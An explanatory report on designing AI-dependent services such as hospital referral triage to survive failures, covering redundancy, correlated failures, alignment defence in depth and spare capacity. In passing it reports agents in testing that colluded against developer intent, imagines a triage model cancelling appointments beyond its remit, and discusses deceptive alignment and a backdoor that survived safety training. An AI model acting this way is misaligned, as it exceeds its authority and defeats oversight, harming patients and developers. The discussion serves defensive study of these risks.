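# Redundancy, diversity and degeneracy as protection against AI failures

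## The three ideas and the AI failures they guard against

Redundancy, diversity and degeneracy are three ways to design a system to keep working when a part fails. Redundancy means having spare parts, usually copies of the part in use. Diversity means using parts that differ from one another. Degeneracy, a term from biology, means having parts that are built quite differently but can do the same job when needed. Engineers have long relied on spare and differing parts in aircraft, power grids and nuclear plants. Organisations now face the same choices when their daily work depends on artificial intelligence (AI), often through a model that another company owns and operates.

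Redundancy, diversity and degeneracy protect a service only to the extent that its parts don't fail for the same reason. A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first, and programs from two rival companies may run in the same building, where one power cut could stop both.

### A hospital that sorts referrals

When a family doctor refers a patient to a hospital specialist, someone at the hospital has to decide how soon the patient should be seen. This sorting by urgency is called triage. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* reports that in most services for diseases of the joints and immune system, a senior doctor reads the referral letters, which range from emergencies that threaten a patient's sight to worn joints that can safely wait for months. Tahir, Gollapalli and Salman, in *Automating referral intake and triage*, put the number of referrals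 to Irish hospitals at about 1.8 million a year. Some hospitals have begun to use language models for triage. These are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply. Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool*, report on one that works inside the electronic health record and triages surgical patients.

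Suppose a hospital receives 400 referral letters every working day and uses a language model to mark each one urgent, soon or routine. Its managers want a backup.

The simplest backup is a second copy of the same model. The hospital runs the model on two separate servers, and a small program sends letters to the second whenever the first does not answer. This is redundancy: having more components for a function than the function needs when all of them work. Engineers use the word broadly, and the safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts alternatives as redundant whether they are identical or diverse. *Networked buffering*, a paper on biological systems, uses the word only for identical components with identical functions. The narrower sense makes the three ideas easier to tell apart, so from here on redundancy means copies unless another kind is specified.

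The managers could instead rent models from two different companies. Diversity is difference among the components that serve a function, and the IAEA's definition includes its purpose, which is to make a shared failure less likely. The components may differ in manufacturer, design team or working principle. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* divides diversity into the number of types (variety), how evenly a population is spread over them (balance) and how much they differ (disparity). Two models from two companies have a variety of two, and splitting the letters equally between them gives perfect balance, but their disparity depends on whether they differ in ways that matter for a letter about a headache. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that models with similar training data and techniques tend to share weaknesses, so even systems built on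 different models can form a monoculture, a population of components that fail alike.

A third arrangement keeps one model and adds two quite different ways of sorting letters. One is a form that the family doctor fills in and that is scored by fixed rules. For example, a patient over 50 with a new headache and pain on chewing goes to the top of the pile, whatever else the letter contains. The other is a group of clerks whom the hospital has trained to sort letters by a list of warning signs, and who can ask a doctor when in doubt. The form resembles a real system called Bloom, which applies triage rules that clinicians have defined. Tahir and colleagues tried Bloom on 200 referrals to a Dublin breast clinic.

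This third arrangement is degenerate in the biologists' sense. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, adds that such elements can replace one another under some conditions and do distinct things under others. On most days the clerks book appointments and answer the telephone, while the model also summarises letters for the consultants. They overlap only in the sorting. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* gives the example of a boat, which has redundancy if it has twin engines and degeneracy if it has sails and oars.

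Under the IAEA's glossary, the model, the form and the clerks count as diverse because they work on different principles. Degeneracy adds a partial overlap in function between parts that also do other work. Planners usually avoid such overlap. Whitacre observes that they tend to give each component a single function fixed in advance, and to get robustness (the system's keeping its function when parts fail or conditions change) from spares that they can predict and control.

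### Slack and shared causes

A backup also needs slack, which is capacity that an organisation leaves unused in normal times and can draw on when something fails. If a trained clerk can sort ten letters an hour, five clerks need a full eight-hour day to sort 400 letters. If a hospital's five clerks already spend that day on the telephone, it cannot rely on them as a backup. Electricity grids have a formal rule for this, the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to keep working within its limits after the loss of any single component.

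General practices already face this question. Under the plans in NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, patients can use an AI triage tool in the health service's app or still contact their doctor in the traditional ways. In a first trial at a practice in Sussex, the number of people queuing on the telephone fell by 29%. If the app stopped working, those people would presumably call again, so the telephone remains a fallback only while the practice keeps enough staff to answer.

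Whether a backup with enough slack helps depends on why the first component failed. Two failures are independent when knowing that one component has failed does not change the probability that the other has. A worn-out disk in one of the hospital's servers is generally no reason to expect a worn-out disk in the other. But if one copy of a language model regularly and wrongly marks a certain kind of letter as routine, a second copy of that model will too, even though their replies may differ because language models choose words with some randomness.

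A common-mode failure is the failure of several components from a shared cause. In nuclear engineering, the IAEA calls any such event a "common cause failure" and reserves "common mode failure" for cases in which the components also fail in the same way. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) also requires the faults to exist at the same time or within a short interval. The distinction matters little for the hospital, so "common-mode failure" can serve for both.

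Backups can also fail unnoticed. The IAEA's glossary warns that a failure in a backup system may stay hidden until the system is tested or needed in an emergency. For example, clerks who have not sorted a letter in two years may have lost the skill, or a second model's access key may have expired. One remedy is to keep both the main system and the backup in regular use. NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* describes a pilot in which the Scottish health board NHS Lothian, from January 2019, ran referrals through an AI system while clinicians kept making the decisions. This saves no labour while it lasts, but it keeps the clinicians in practice and lets their decisions be compared with the AI's throughout.

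### Four ways an AI service can fail

The most visible failure is an outage, in which the hospital sends a letter to the model and gets no answer. Ookla, a company that measures network performance, counted 51 days of major disruption at leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Ookla counted any day on which users filed more than ten times a service's normal number of reports, so the figures are based on complaints, not the suppliers' own logs.

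Wrong answers are harder to notice because the service keeps running. In triage, they take two forms: under-triage (an urgent patient waits) and over-triage (a patient who could wait takes an urgent slot). *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, a protocol for a systematic review, lists the rates of both among its safety outcomes. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested models from several companies on the records of 39,375 emergency patients, with each model assigning every patient to one of 15 categories. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the physicians most often, in 67.1% of cases; DeepSeek agreed in 66.8%. Newer models may well do better, and a disagreement with a physician is not always an error. The more worrying result for a hospital is that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker on categories that depend on severity, including the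 shock room, and put many of those patients under internal medicine.

An agent is a model that can take actions through other software, such as booking an appointment. It acts outside its instructions when it does something nobody authorised. Gradient Institute describes agents in training and testing at leading AI laboratories in 2026 that found one another and began working together, although their developers had meant each to work alone. A milder example at the hospital would be a model that is meant only to sort letters but starts cancelling routine appointments to make room for urgent ones.

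The remaining failure comes from a decision by a supplier, meaning any company whose model, cloud, chips or software the service depends on. A supplier may withdraw a model or change it. A change can do more harm because the service keeps running under the same name, and nobody at the hospital has a reason to check whether it still marks the same letters as urgent.

The hospital's three backups cover these failures very unevenly.

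| Failure | Two copies of one model | Two models from different companies | Model, form and clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service unavailable | Covers a broken server, but not a fault across the supplier's whole service | Covers it unless both models depend on the same lower layer | Covers it at the clerks' pace, if they can still open the letters |
| Wrong answers | Hardly any cover, since both copies have the same weaknesses | Covers errors that only one model makes, if both process every letter | Covers cases that the rules name and letters that a clerk also reads |
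| Acts outside its instructions | No cover | Little cover, unless the second model checks actions before they take effect | Keeps the sorting going after staff disconnect the model, but does not undo its actions |
| Supplier withdraws or changes the model | No cover | Covers a withdrawal by one company; a silent change shows only if staff compare answers | Covers a withdrawal for as long as the hospital can spare the clerks |

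A standby model catches no wrong answers, because it processes letters only when the first model produces no output. To catch errors, both models have to process every letter, so the hospital pays for two, and someone has to settle the letters on which they differ. Even then, comparing the models doesn't reveal a mistake that both make. Gradient Institute points out that such a mistake looks just like confirmation, and recommends checks that use different methods, such as human review and fixed rules. The emergency department scores illustrate the difficulty, since 67.1% and 66.8% could come from two models that fail on the same patients or on different ones.

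A spare can't undo what a model does outside its instructions. Clerks can take over the sorting once someone has disconnected the model, but the appointments it cancelled stay cancelled. The hospital would do better to limit what the model's account can do in the booking system, or to put a rule-based check between the model and the system.

The backup a hospital needs also depends on how long the model is unavailable. In a three-hour outage about 150 letters would pile up, and most could wait until the afternoon. A permanent withdrawal would require five clerks every day until the hospital had tested a replacement. *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends falling back on simple deterministic methods when a model is unavailable, such as keyword search in place of an AI summary. It is more doubtful about switching automatically to another company's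 model. This advice seems sound for an interruption of hours, but a keyword list is a poor long-term substitute for reading the letters.

### The layers under an AI service

An AI service depends on several layers, often run by different companies. The lowest layer is the power supply and the data centre, the building that houses and cools the computers. The chips in those computers carry out the calculations. A cloud company rents out this computing capacity, along with login and routing services, and the model runs on it. The top layer is the application, which at the hospital is the program that takes a letter from the patient record, sends it to the model and writes the answer back. Updates can change any of these layers, and a faulty update can disable every copy that receives it, however many there are.

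Faults in different layers look much alike from the outside. According to Broadband Breakfast's summary of Ookla's analysis, a request may stall because of a fault in any of several places, such as the application, the software that coordinates the model's work, the cloud, the login service or the delivery network. Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues that a business that builds on AI takes on the AI company's risks as well as the cloud company's.

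Two services that use different AI models can therefore depend on the same infrastructure. Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are competing models, but Anthropic has agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and Grok depends on SpaceX's computing centre in Memphis. A hospital that used Claude and kept Grok as its spare would have models designed by two different companies, but both might rely on SpaceX for computing. Both models failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, as did OpenAI's ChatGPT, though no common cause for all three has emerged. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing one site would not necessarily stop Claude altogether. Customers can rarely see how the load is divided. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm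 Forrester, told ITPro that businesses should map their dependencies down to the underlying infrastructure, and that suppliers need to be more open for this to be possible.

The hospital can also create a shared layer of its own. Both models receive their letters through one application, so a fault there stops both. Even the clerks depend on that layer if they read the letters on the same record system. When the hospital's network goes down, they have nothing to sort unless somebody has printed the letters.

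### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show how much protection a second or third component gives, but the failure rates and the links between failures must come from elsewhere. According to the IAEA's glossary, there is no generally recognised way to quantify the reliability of software. Experiments can isolate a cause because researchers choose the conditions. For *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 hypothetical referrals for eyelid and eye-socket conditions and compared five language models with expert triage. Every model faced the same test, but the results don't show how the models would cope with real letters. Field data come from systems in ordinary use and can give actual failure rates if enough failures occur. Common-mode failures are rare. Chatri and colleagues report about one event,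 counting partial impairments, per hundred years of observing a group of similar components in a nuclear plant. Nine countries therefore pool their records, but only ten of the 2,197 events in their database concern digital control equipment. Accident investigators can trace a chain of causes that nobody had thought to test for, but they study cases in which the backups failed, so they cannot tell how often backups work. A survey can establish how many hospitals have a second supplier or a written fallback plan, but not whether the plan works, since a manager may truthfully report having one without ever having switched the model off for a day to try it.

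## What probability theory promises and how shared causes limit it

A backup helps most when it fails independently of the component it backs up. Each component has some probability p of failing on a single demand, meaning one occasion when the service has to work, such as one referral letter. If failures are independent, the probability that several components fail together is the product of their separate probabilities. A service that needs only one of its n components to work therefore fails with probability pⁿ. If p is 1%, two components both fail on 0.01% of demands, and three all fail on 0.0001%. Of the hospital's 400 letters a day, one component would fail on four. Two would fail together about once in 25 working days, and three about once in ten years.

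The formula pⁿ applies only if someone can recognise a failure and switch to a component that still works. An outage is easy to recognise, but when two models disagree about a letter, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. A common remedy is to run three models and take the majority. The vote fails if two or all three models are wrong. Each of the three possible pairs is wrong, with the third model right, with probability p²(1−p), so the total probability of failure is 3p²(1−p) + p³. At p = 1% this is about 0.03%, or one letter every eight working days. A majority of three therefore fails less than a thirtieth as often as one model, but three times as often as two components of which either is enough. If p is above 50%, the vote fails more often than a single model.

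### The beta factor

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous systems often allow for shared causes with a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with its backups. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes it as the probability that, when one channel of a system fails, a common cause has made the others fail too.

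If p = 1% and β = 10%, causes that stop every component at once account for a tenth of each component's failures, or 0.1% of demands. The remaining failures, on 0.9% of demands, are independent. Two components therefore fail together on 0.1% + (0.9%)² of demands, or about 0.108%, and three on 0.1% + (0.9%)³, or about 0.100%. The first backup reduces failures about ninefold, and the second adds almost nothing. However many copies the hospital buys, the failure rate can't fall below βp, so redundancy can reduce failures by at most a factor of 1/β, which here is ten.

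The few data that Littlewood cites put β between 0.07 and 0.4. At p = 1%, two components would then fail together on between 0.08% and 0.40% of demands, roughly eight to forty times the rate expected if they failed independently. He also reports how reliable the components must be for a two-out-of-three system to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. They could fail on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but must fail on less than 0.5% with a realistic allowance for common causes.

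The beta factor also rests on the assumption, which Littlewood questions, that shared failures fall in proportion to other failures as components improve. If engineers halve the independent failures from 0.9% to 0.45% of demands and leave the shared causes as they were, each component fails on only 0.55% of demands. But β rises to 18%, and two components still fail together on 0.102% of demands. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether this happens. If it does, a hospital could buy a much more accurate model and find that the model and its backup miss almost as many of the same letters as before.

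### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The beta factor measures the proportion of failures that are shared but does not explain why they are shared. Two copies of a program fail together because they contain the same mistakes, but the reason programs written by separate teams would fail together is less obvious. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) attributes this to some inputs being harder than others.

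Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. A team that writes a program in effect draws one at random from this population, and two teams that never communicate make two independent draws. On any particular input x, both programs then fail with probability θ(x)². The user doesn't know which input will come next, so what matters is the average of θ² over all inputs, and this average has two parts:

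P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two separately written programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is that square plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. The programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which raises the probability that the other fails too.

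Suppose that 5% of letters are hard, that each version fails on 20% of the hard letters, and that neither fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of all letters, as before. Both fail on 20% × 20% = 4% of the hard letters, or 0.2% of all letters, which is twenty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. When one version fails, the other also fails 20% of the time, although its overall failure rate is 1%.

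The arrangements compare as follows when each component fails on 1% of demands:

| Arrangement | Independent failures | 10% shared causes | 5% of inputs hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components, either is enough | 0.01% | 0.108% | 0.2% |
| Three components, any one is enough | 0.0001% | 0.100% | 0.04% |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 0.124% | 0.52% |

A third component barely helps in the beta-factor calculation, because a shared cause makes every component fail at once. When failures come from hard inputs instead, a third component reduces them fivefold, because each version still has an 80% chance of handling a hard letter correctly. A hospital considering a third model therefore needs to know how often the first two fail together and whether any model would fail on the same letters. No method of combining models can give the right answer for a letter that all of them get wrong, so the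 co-failure rate limits what any combination can achieve.

Voting does badly on hard inputs. In the example it only halves the error rate, and with a slightly different pattern of failures it increases the rate. If 1.25% of letters are hard and each version fails on 80% of those, a single version still fails on 1% of letters, but a majority of three fails on 1.12%, because the majority is usually wrong on a hard letter. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting helps on average as long as no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail. They also construct a case in which seven versions work best and adding more makes the system worse.

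Their main example uses figures they considered plausible but had not measured. About 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion then takes 17 versions, compared with five under the independence formula. Experiments have since found the excess joint failures that the theory predicts. Knight and Leveson first found them with human programmers in 1986, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found them with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

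Littlewood describes a similar model for hardware, which Hughes published in 1987. In this model, identical components, such as two pumps of one design in an emergency cooling system, operate in varying conditions. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Two copies of a language model, whose replies vary at random, are more like these pumps than like two separately written programs.

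These results are averages over the programs or components a buyer might have obtained, but each buyer gets one particular pair. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with four possible programs and five possible demands. Two programs drawn at random have a 0.37% probability of failing together, about 110 times what it would be if they failed independently. But two of the four programs fail on exactly the same demands, while another two never fail on the same demand.

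They conclude that we can only know how good a particular pair is by measuring it. They calculate that to be 99% confident that a system fails on at most 0.01% of demands, we would need to see about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure. Our hospital would need 115 working days of letters in which the two models were never both wrong on the same letter, and someone would have to establish the right answer for every letter.

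### Methods that find different inputs hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all teams draw from the same population of programs, so the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. Each version can come from a different development method, and each method has its own hard inputs. If θA(x) and θB(x) are the failure probabilities under methods A and B, then

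P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and then both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If version A stays as it was in the earlier example and version B's hard letters move to a different 5%, each version still fails on 1% of letters, but they never fail together because no letter is hard for both. This holds only if neither version ever fails on an easy letter, which would not be true of any real system. Partial overlap is more realistic. If half of A's hard letters are also hard for B, the two fail together on 0.1% of letters, which is ten times the rate if their failures were independent. Joint failure drops to the independent rate of 0.01% only when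 the overlap falls to a twentieth, the amount expected by chance.

To make failures less likely to coincide, software developers can require teams to use different programming languages or testing methods. For hardware, Littlewood suggests buying from manufacturers that test their products under different kinds of stress, because each then weeds out different weak components. A hospital that sorts letters with both a language model and a form scored by fixed rules has a similar advantage, because the two methods find different cases hard. A long, rambling letter may confuse the model, while the form asks the family doctor a few direct questions. The form will miss a rare disease that no rule covers, though the model may recognise it from the description. But if the doctor never asked about the patient's eyesight, neither method has the information it needs.

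Cases like that push the covariance up, and Littlewood thinks it is unlikely to be negative in practice. He claims only that, other things being equal, two methods do no worse than two draws from one population. Littlewood and Miller derive an optimal way to assign methods to versions for certain systems that need only one working version. For systems that need two of three versions to work, they find no simple rule that designers could apply without knowing things they can't check.

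### Training several models on one set of data

Which inputs are hard for an AI model depends partly on its training data. A type of patient missing from the data may be hard for every model trained on it. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with a single data set can train k models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person.

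Cohen and colleagues use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard mathematical framework in which a learning algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1−δ, a model whose error rate is within ε of the best in its class. They apply this requirement to each of the k models and add a limit on the conjunctive error, the event that all k models misclassify the same input. An algorithm has expected monoculture robustness at level γ if the probability of that event, averaged over inputs, is at most γ. Individual monoculture robustness applies the limit to one particular input. It is the stricter standard because the average can be low even when every model misclassifies a particular patient.

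Joint errors can come from shared training data. Suppose one letter in 1,000 describes a certain rare disease, and the developer trains every model on the same 1,000 letters. With probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, the set contains no example of the disease, and all the models may miss it. Reducing that probability to 1% takes about 4,600 letters. Cohen and colleagues generalize this result, proving that for some learning problems, any algorithm needs a data set larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ) to reduce the joint error on a particular input to γ.

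Joint errors can also come from random choices that the algorithm makes during training. Retraining on the same data with new random choices may then give a model that is right where the first was wrong. Cohen and colleagues guarantee a benefit if the algorithm is "pointwise replicable", meaning that, with the random choices held fixed, two data sets from the same source lead to the same prediction for a given input with probability at least 1−ρ. If a single training run gets the input wrong with probability q, and q is below one half, then k runs on the same data are all wrong with probability at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ for at least a share 1−√ρ of the data sets the developer might have drawn. With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, three models are all wrong with probability at most 0.8% for at least 90% of data sets.

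A developer with three times as much data could train each model on a separate set. All three would then be wrong with probability q³, or 0.0125%. Replicable algorithms also need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend separate sets unless the developer wants replicability for another reason.

The results are theorems without experiments, and they cover only yes-or-no classification where every input has one fixed correct answer. They don't cover triage, because it has several categories and doctors disagree about some letters.

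The main analysis also leaves out the common case where several companies adapt the same pretrained model. An appendix covers it briefly, and the argument is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, with the pretrained model in place of the input. Suppose one in ten of the available pretrained models has a weakness that makes its adapted versions miss a certain kind of letter half the time, and the others don't. Two companies that choose their pretrained models independently both miss such a letter with probability 0.25%. If both adapt the same model, the probability is 2.5%. Repeating only the adaptation generally can't repair a weakness in the pretrained model.

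### Layers of AI safety measures

AI developers also apply the reasoning about backups to safety. Defence in depth means using several protections, so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles. They imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 10%. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that probability is still 10%, and a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be a tenth as likely to fail.

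To find out which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems that don't cause harm. They set these against seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

- developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety, including any loss of performance;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals (deceptive alignment);
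- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow harmful task produces harmful behaviour in many other areas (emergent misalignment);
- checking an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

For each technique they argued from the research literature whether each condition could make it fail. Their chart gives these results:

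| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better-rated ones | Capability jumps, deception, emergent misalignment, hard checking, poor carry-over |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers by written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
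| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard checking, poor carry-over; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, poor carry-over |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
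| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | Cost, poor carry-over |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to present methods share five conditions that could make them fail. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap largely to the techniques' shared training process, in which developers first train a model on a large body of text and then adjust its behaviour. They conclude that relying on these three alone carries a high risk. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because most conditions that could make one fail would not do the same to the other, but Dung and Mai knew of no leading AI system that used debate in its training. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but they require sacrifices that commercial developers are unlikely to accept.

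Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their chart are doubtful. For example, the chart lists iterated amplification as unaffected by deception and collusion, but they acknowledge in the text that both could affect it.

A larger difficulty is that techniques can share a failure condition without all failing when it arises. Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, which could mean 20% or 100%. Suppose ten techniques protect a system, and a condition such as deceptive alignment has a 5% probability of arising. If the condition always defeats every technique, all ten fail together with probability at least 5%. If each technique instead has an independent 20% chance of failing under that condition, the condition arises and all ten fail about once in 200 million cases. The chart would look the same either way.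 To tell these cases apart, researchers need to apply several techniques to one system and count how often all of them fail. Dung and Mai cite one such result, by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, in which three standard training methods, used together, could fail to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

They also left out safety tests and the monitoring of systems in use. These layers work differently from training and may well fail for different reasons. But a monitor adapted from the same pretrained model as the system it checks could miss the same things.

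Dung and Mai suggest that developers adding a layer of protection should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of the techniques already in place. Suppose the existing protection fails in 10% of cases. Adding a technique that fails in only 5% of cases, all of them cases in which the existing protection also fails, lowers the joint failure rate to 5%. Adding one that fails in 20% of cases, independently of the existing protection, lowers it to 2%.

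## Spare capacity, the N-1 criterion and the cost of slack

The calculations so far assume that any component still working can do the whole job, but a backup that is already busy can't. This problem is acute in power grids, because when a line fails, its load moves immediately to other lines, whether or not they have room. Grid operators therefore keep some capacity free and use the N-1 criterion to decide how much.

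### The rule as grid operators apply it

Most of the world's power systems operate under the N-1 criterion, according to *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)* (2018). The bodies that write the North American version, including the council that became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), were created after a blackout on 9 November 1965 that affected some 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Until then, power companies had followed shared criteria voluntarily, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 2*. After another major blackout in the region in 2003, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* listed the N-1 criterion among seven key concepts behind NERC's standards, which are now mandatory.

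NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, in force since July 2023, requires less as more components fail. After the loss of a single generator, line or transformer, the network must stay stable and within its equipment ratings. With narrow exceptions, planners may not rely on disconnecting customers to achieve this, though customers whose only line has failed may lose power. Planners may rely on disconnections if two lines fail one after the other. The standard requires the least for extreme events, including common-mode failures caused by a hurricane, a cyberattack or a design problem that shuts down similar nuclear plants. Planners only have to study the effects of these events and, if failures would spread, evaluate possible countermeasures.

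In Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires each operator to keep a list of possible failures, or contingencies, and to test the network against it at least every 15 minutes. The operator must add an "exceptional contingency", meaning several simultaneous failures with one cause, when weather or operating conditions make it much more likely or when its impact would be high. After a real failure, the operator must return the network as soon as possible to a state in which it could withstand the loss of another component. Until then, the N-1 criterion doesn't apply, and the network may not withstand a second failure.

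### One contingency check

Suppose substation A, which draws on the wider grid, supplies towns B and C through a triangle of identical lines: A–B, A–C and B–C. Each town uses 60 megawatts (MW), and each line can carry 100 MW. In normal operation A–B and A–C carry 60 MW each and B–C carries nothing, so no line exceeds 60% of its limit.

The operator's software removes A–B from its model of the network and recomputes the flows. All 120 MW now leave A on A–C, and 60 MW of that continues from C to B. A–C is at 120% of its limit, so the network fails the check even though no line has actually failed. Removing A–C instead overloads A–B by the same amount, and removing B–C leaves the flows unchanged.

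One remedy is to run a small generator in B that supplies 20 MW. Substation A then sends out only 100 MW, which either of its lines can carry alone. But the generator has to run before any line fails, even if power from the wider grid is cheaper.

Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, describe how American control rooms apply the N-1 criterion. In their example, one of three parallel lines is out of service, and the other two run near 70% of their limits. An operator can estimate mentally that losing another line would load the last one to 140% of its limit, which violates the criterion. The computer, which solves the flows for the whole network, gives 134.8%. If all three lines were in service and shared the same load equally, each would carry about 47% of its limit, and the network could lose any one of them.

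Operators first try remedies that cost nothing, such as switching lines, and then pay for different generators to run. They disconnect customers only in an emergency. The software may test over 9,000 contingencies per run for a large region. NERC requires an assessment every 30 minutes, but most utilities run one every five minutes.

### The price in capacity

The same reasoning sets a limit for AI suppliers. Suppose n equal suppliers share a load evenly, and each uses a fraction u of its capacity. The total load is nu, measured in units of one supplier's capacity. If one supplier fails, the others have a capacity of n−1, so nu can't exceed n−1, and

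u ≤ (n−1)/n

Under the N-1 criterion, three equal suppliers must each keep a third of their capacity free so that any two can carry the whole load. If two fail together, the survivor would have to carry 3 × 2/3 = 2 times its capacity.

| Equal suppliers | Highest load that allows for one failure | Highest load that allows for two | Load on each survivor if two fail and the reserve covers only one |
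|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | none | no survivor |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 200% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 133% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 113% |

The share of capacity that must be held in reserve shrinks as the number of suppliers grows, but only if they fail separately. If five of ten equal suppliers rent computers from one cloud company, a fault there removes half the capacity, so all ten can safely run at no more than 50%. A "component" therefore has to mean the largest thing that can fail at once. Grid operators allow for this to some extent. Anderson and colleagues note that the list of contingencies includes credible double failures, such as the loss of two lines on the same tower.

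Suppliers that carry unequal shares of the load also need a larger reserve. If one carries 60% of the load, the others must together have enough free capacity for that 60%, however many of them there are.

### How diverted load spreads a failure

When a power line carries too much current, protective equipment disconnects it. As Anderson and colleagues explain, its load then moves to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn until a whole region loses power. (In the Iberian blackout of 2025, excess voltage rather than overload drove the disconnections.) The usual contingency check computes the flows after the first failure but generally doesn't model the disconnections that would follow.

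Suppose five AI suppliers each run at 85% of capacity, slightly above the 80% limit. If one fails and its customers switch to the other four, the load on each rises to 106% of capacity. If the overload makes another fail, the remaining three face 142%. Further failures would leave two suppliers at 213%, then one at 425%. Had all five started at 80%, the first failure would have brought the other four to exactly 100%, without overloading them.

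Unlike a power line, an AI service can refuse work. A supplier that receives twice as many requests as it can handle can reject half and still serve the rest. If it accepts them all, the queue grows until answers arrive too late to use, and customers' programs may add to the load by resending unanswered requests. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of real incidents, recommends automatic switching that accounts for free capacity on the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models.

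Our hospital would want the supplier to accept its urgent letters first, but it doesn't know which letters are urgent until something has sorted them. The form with fixed rules could pick out the letters most likely to be urgent.

A fallback supplier may also have promised the same spare capacity to many customers. If twenty hospitals use one main supplier and all name the same second supplier, a fault at the first sends all twenty to the second within minutes. A hospital that tests the switch on an ordinary day will find plenty of spare capacity, because the other nineteen haven't moved. Diverted demand could therefore make outages at rival suppliers overlap. Such outages did overlap on 3 September 2026, though no common cause is known.

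### Delay close to full capacity

Slack also helps when nothing fails. Letters arrive irregularly and some take longer to read than others, so a queue forms even if a clerk can keep up on average. Let S be the average time needed to sort one letter, u the share of the time the clerk is busy, and W the average time from a letter's arrival until the clerk finishes sorting it.

In the simplest standard model, arrivals and sorting times both vary at random. A new letter finds on average L letters in front of it, including the one on the clerk's desk, so W = S + LS. The average number of letters present, L, equals the arrival rate times W, and the arrival rate times S equals u. Substituting gives W = S + uW, and therefore

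W = S × 1/(1−u)

A clerk who sorts ten letters an hour needs six minutes for each. At 50% load, the average letter is ready 12 minutes after it arrives, twice the sorting time. At 90% load it takes an hour, ten times the sorting time, and raising the load to 95% doubles that to two hours.

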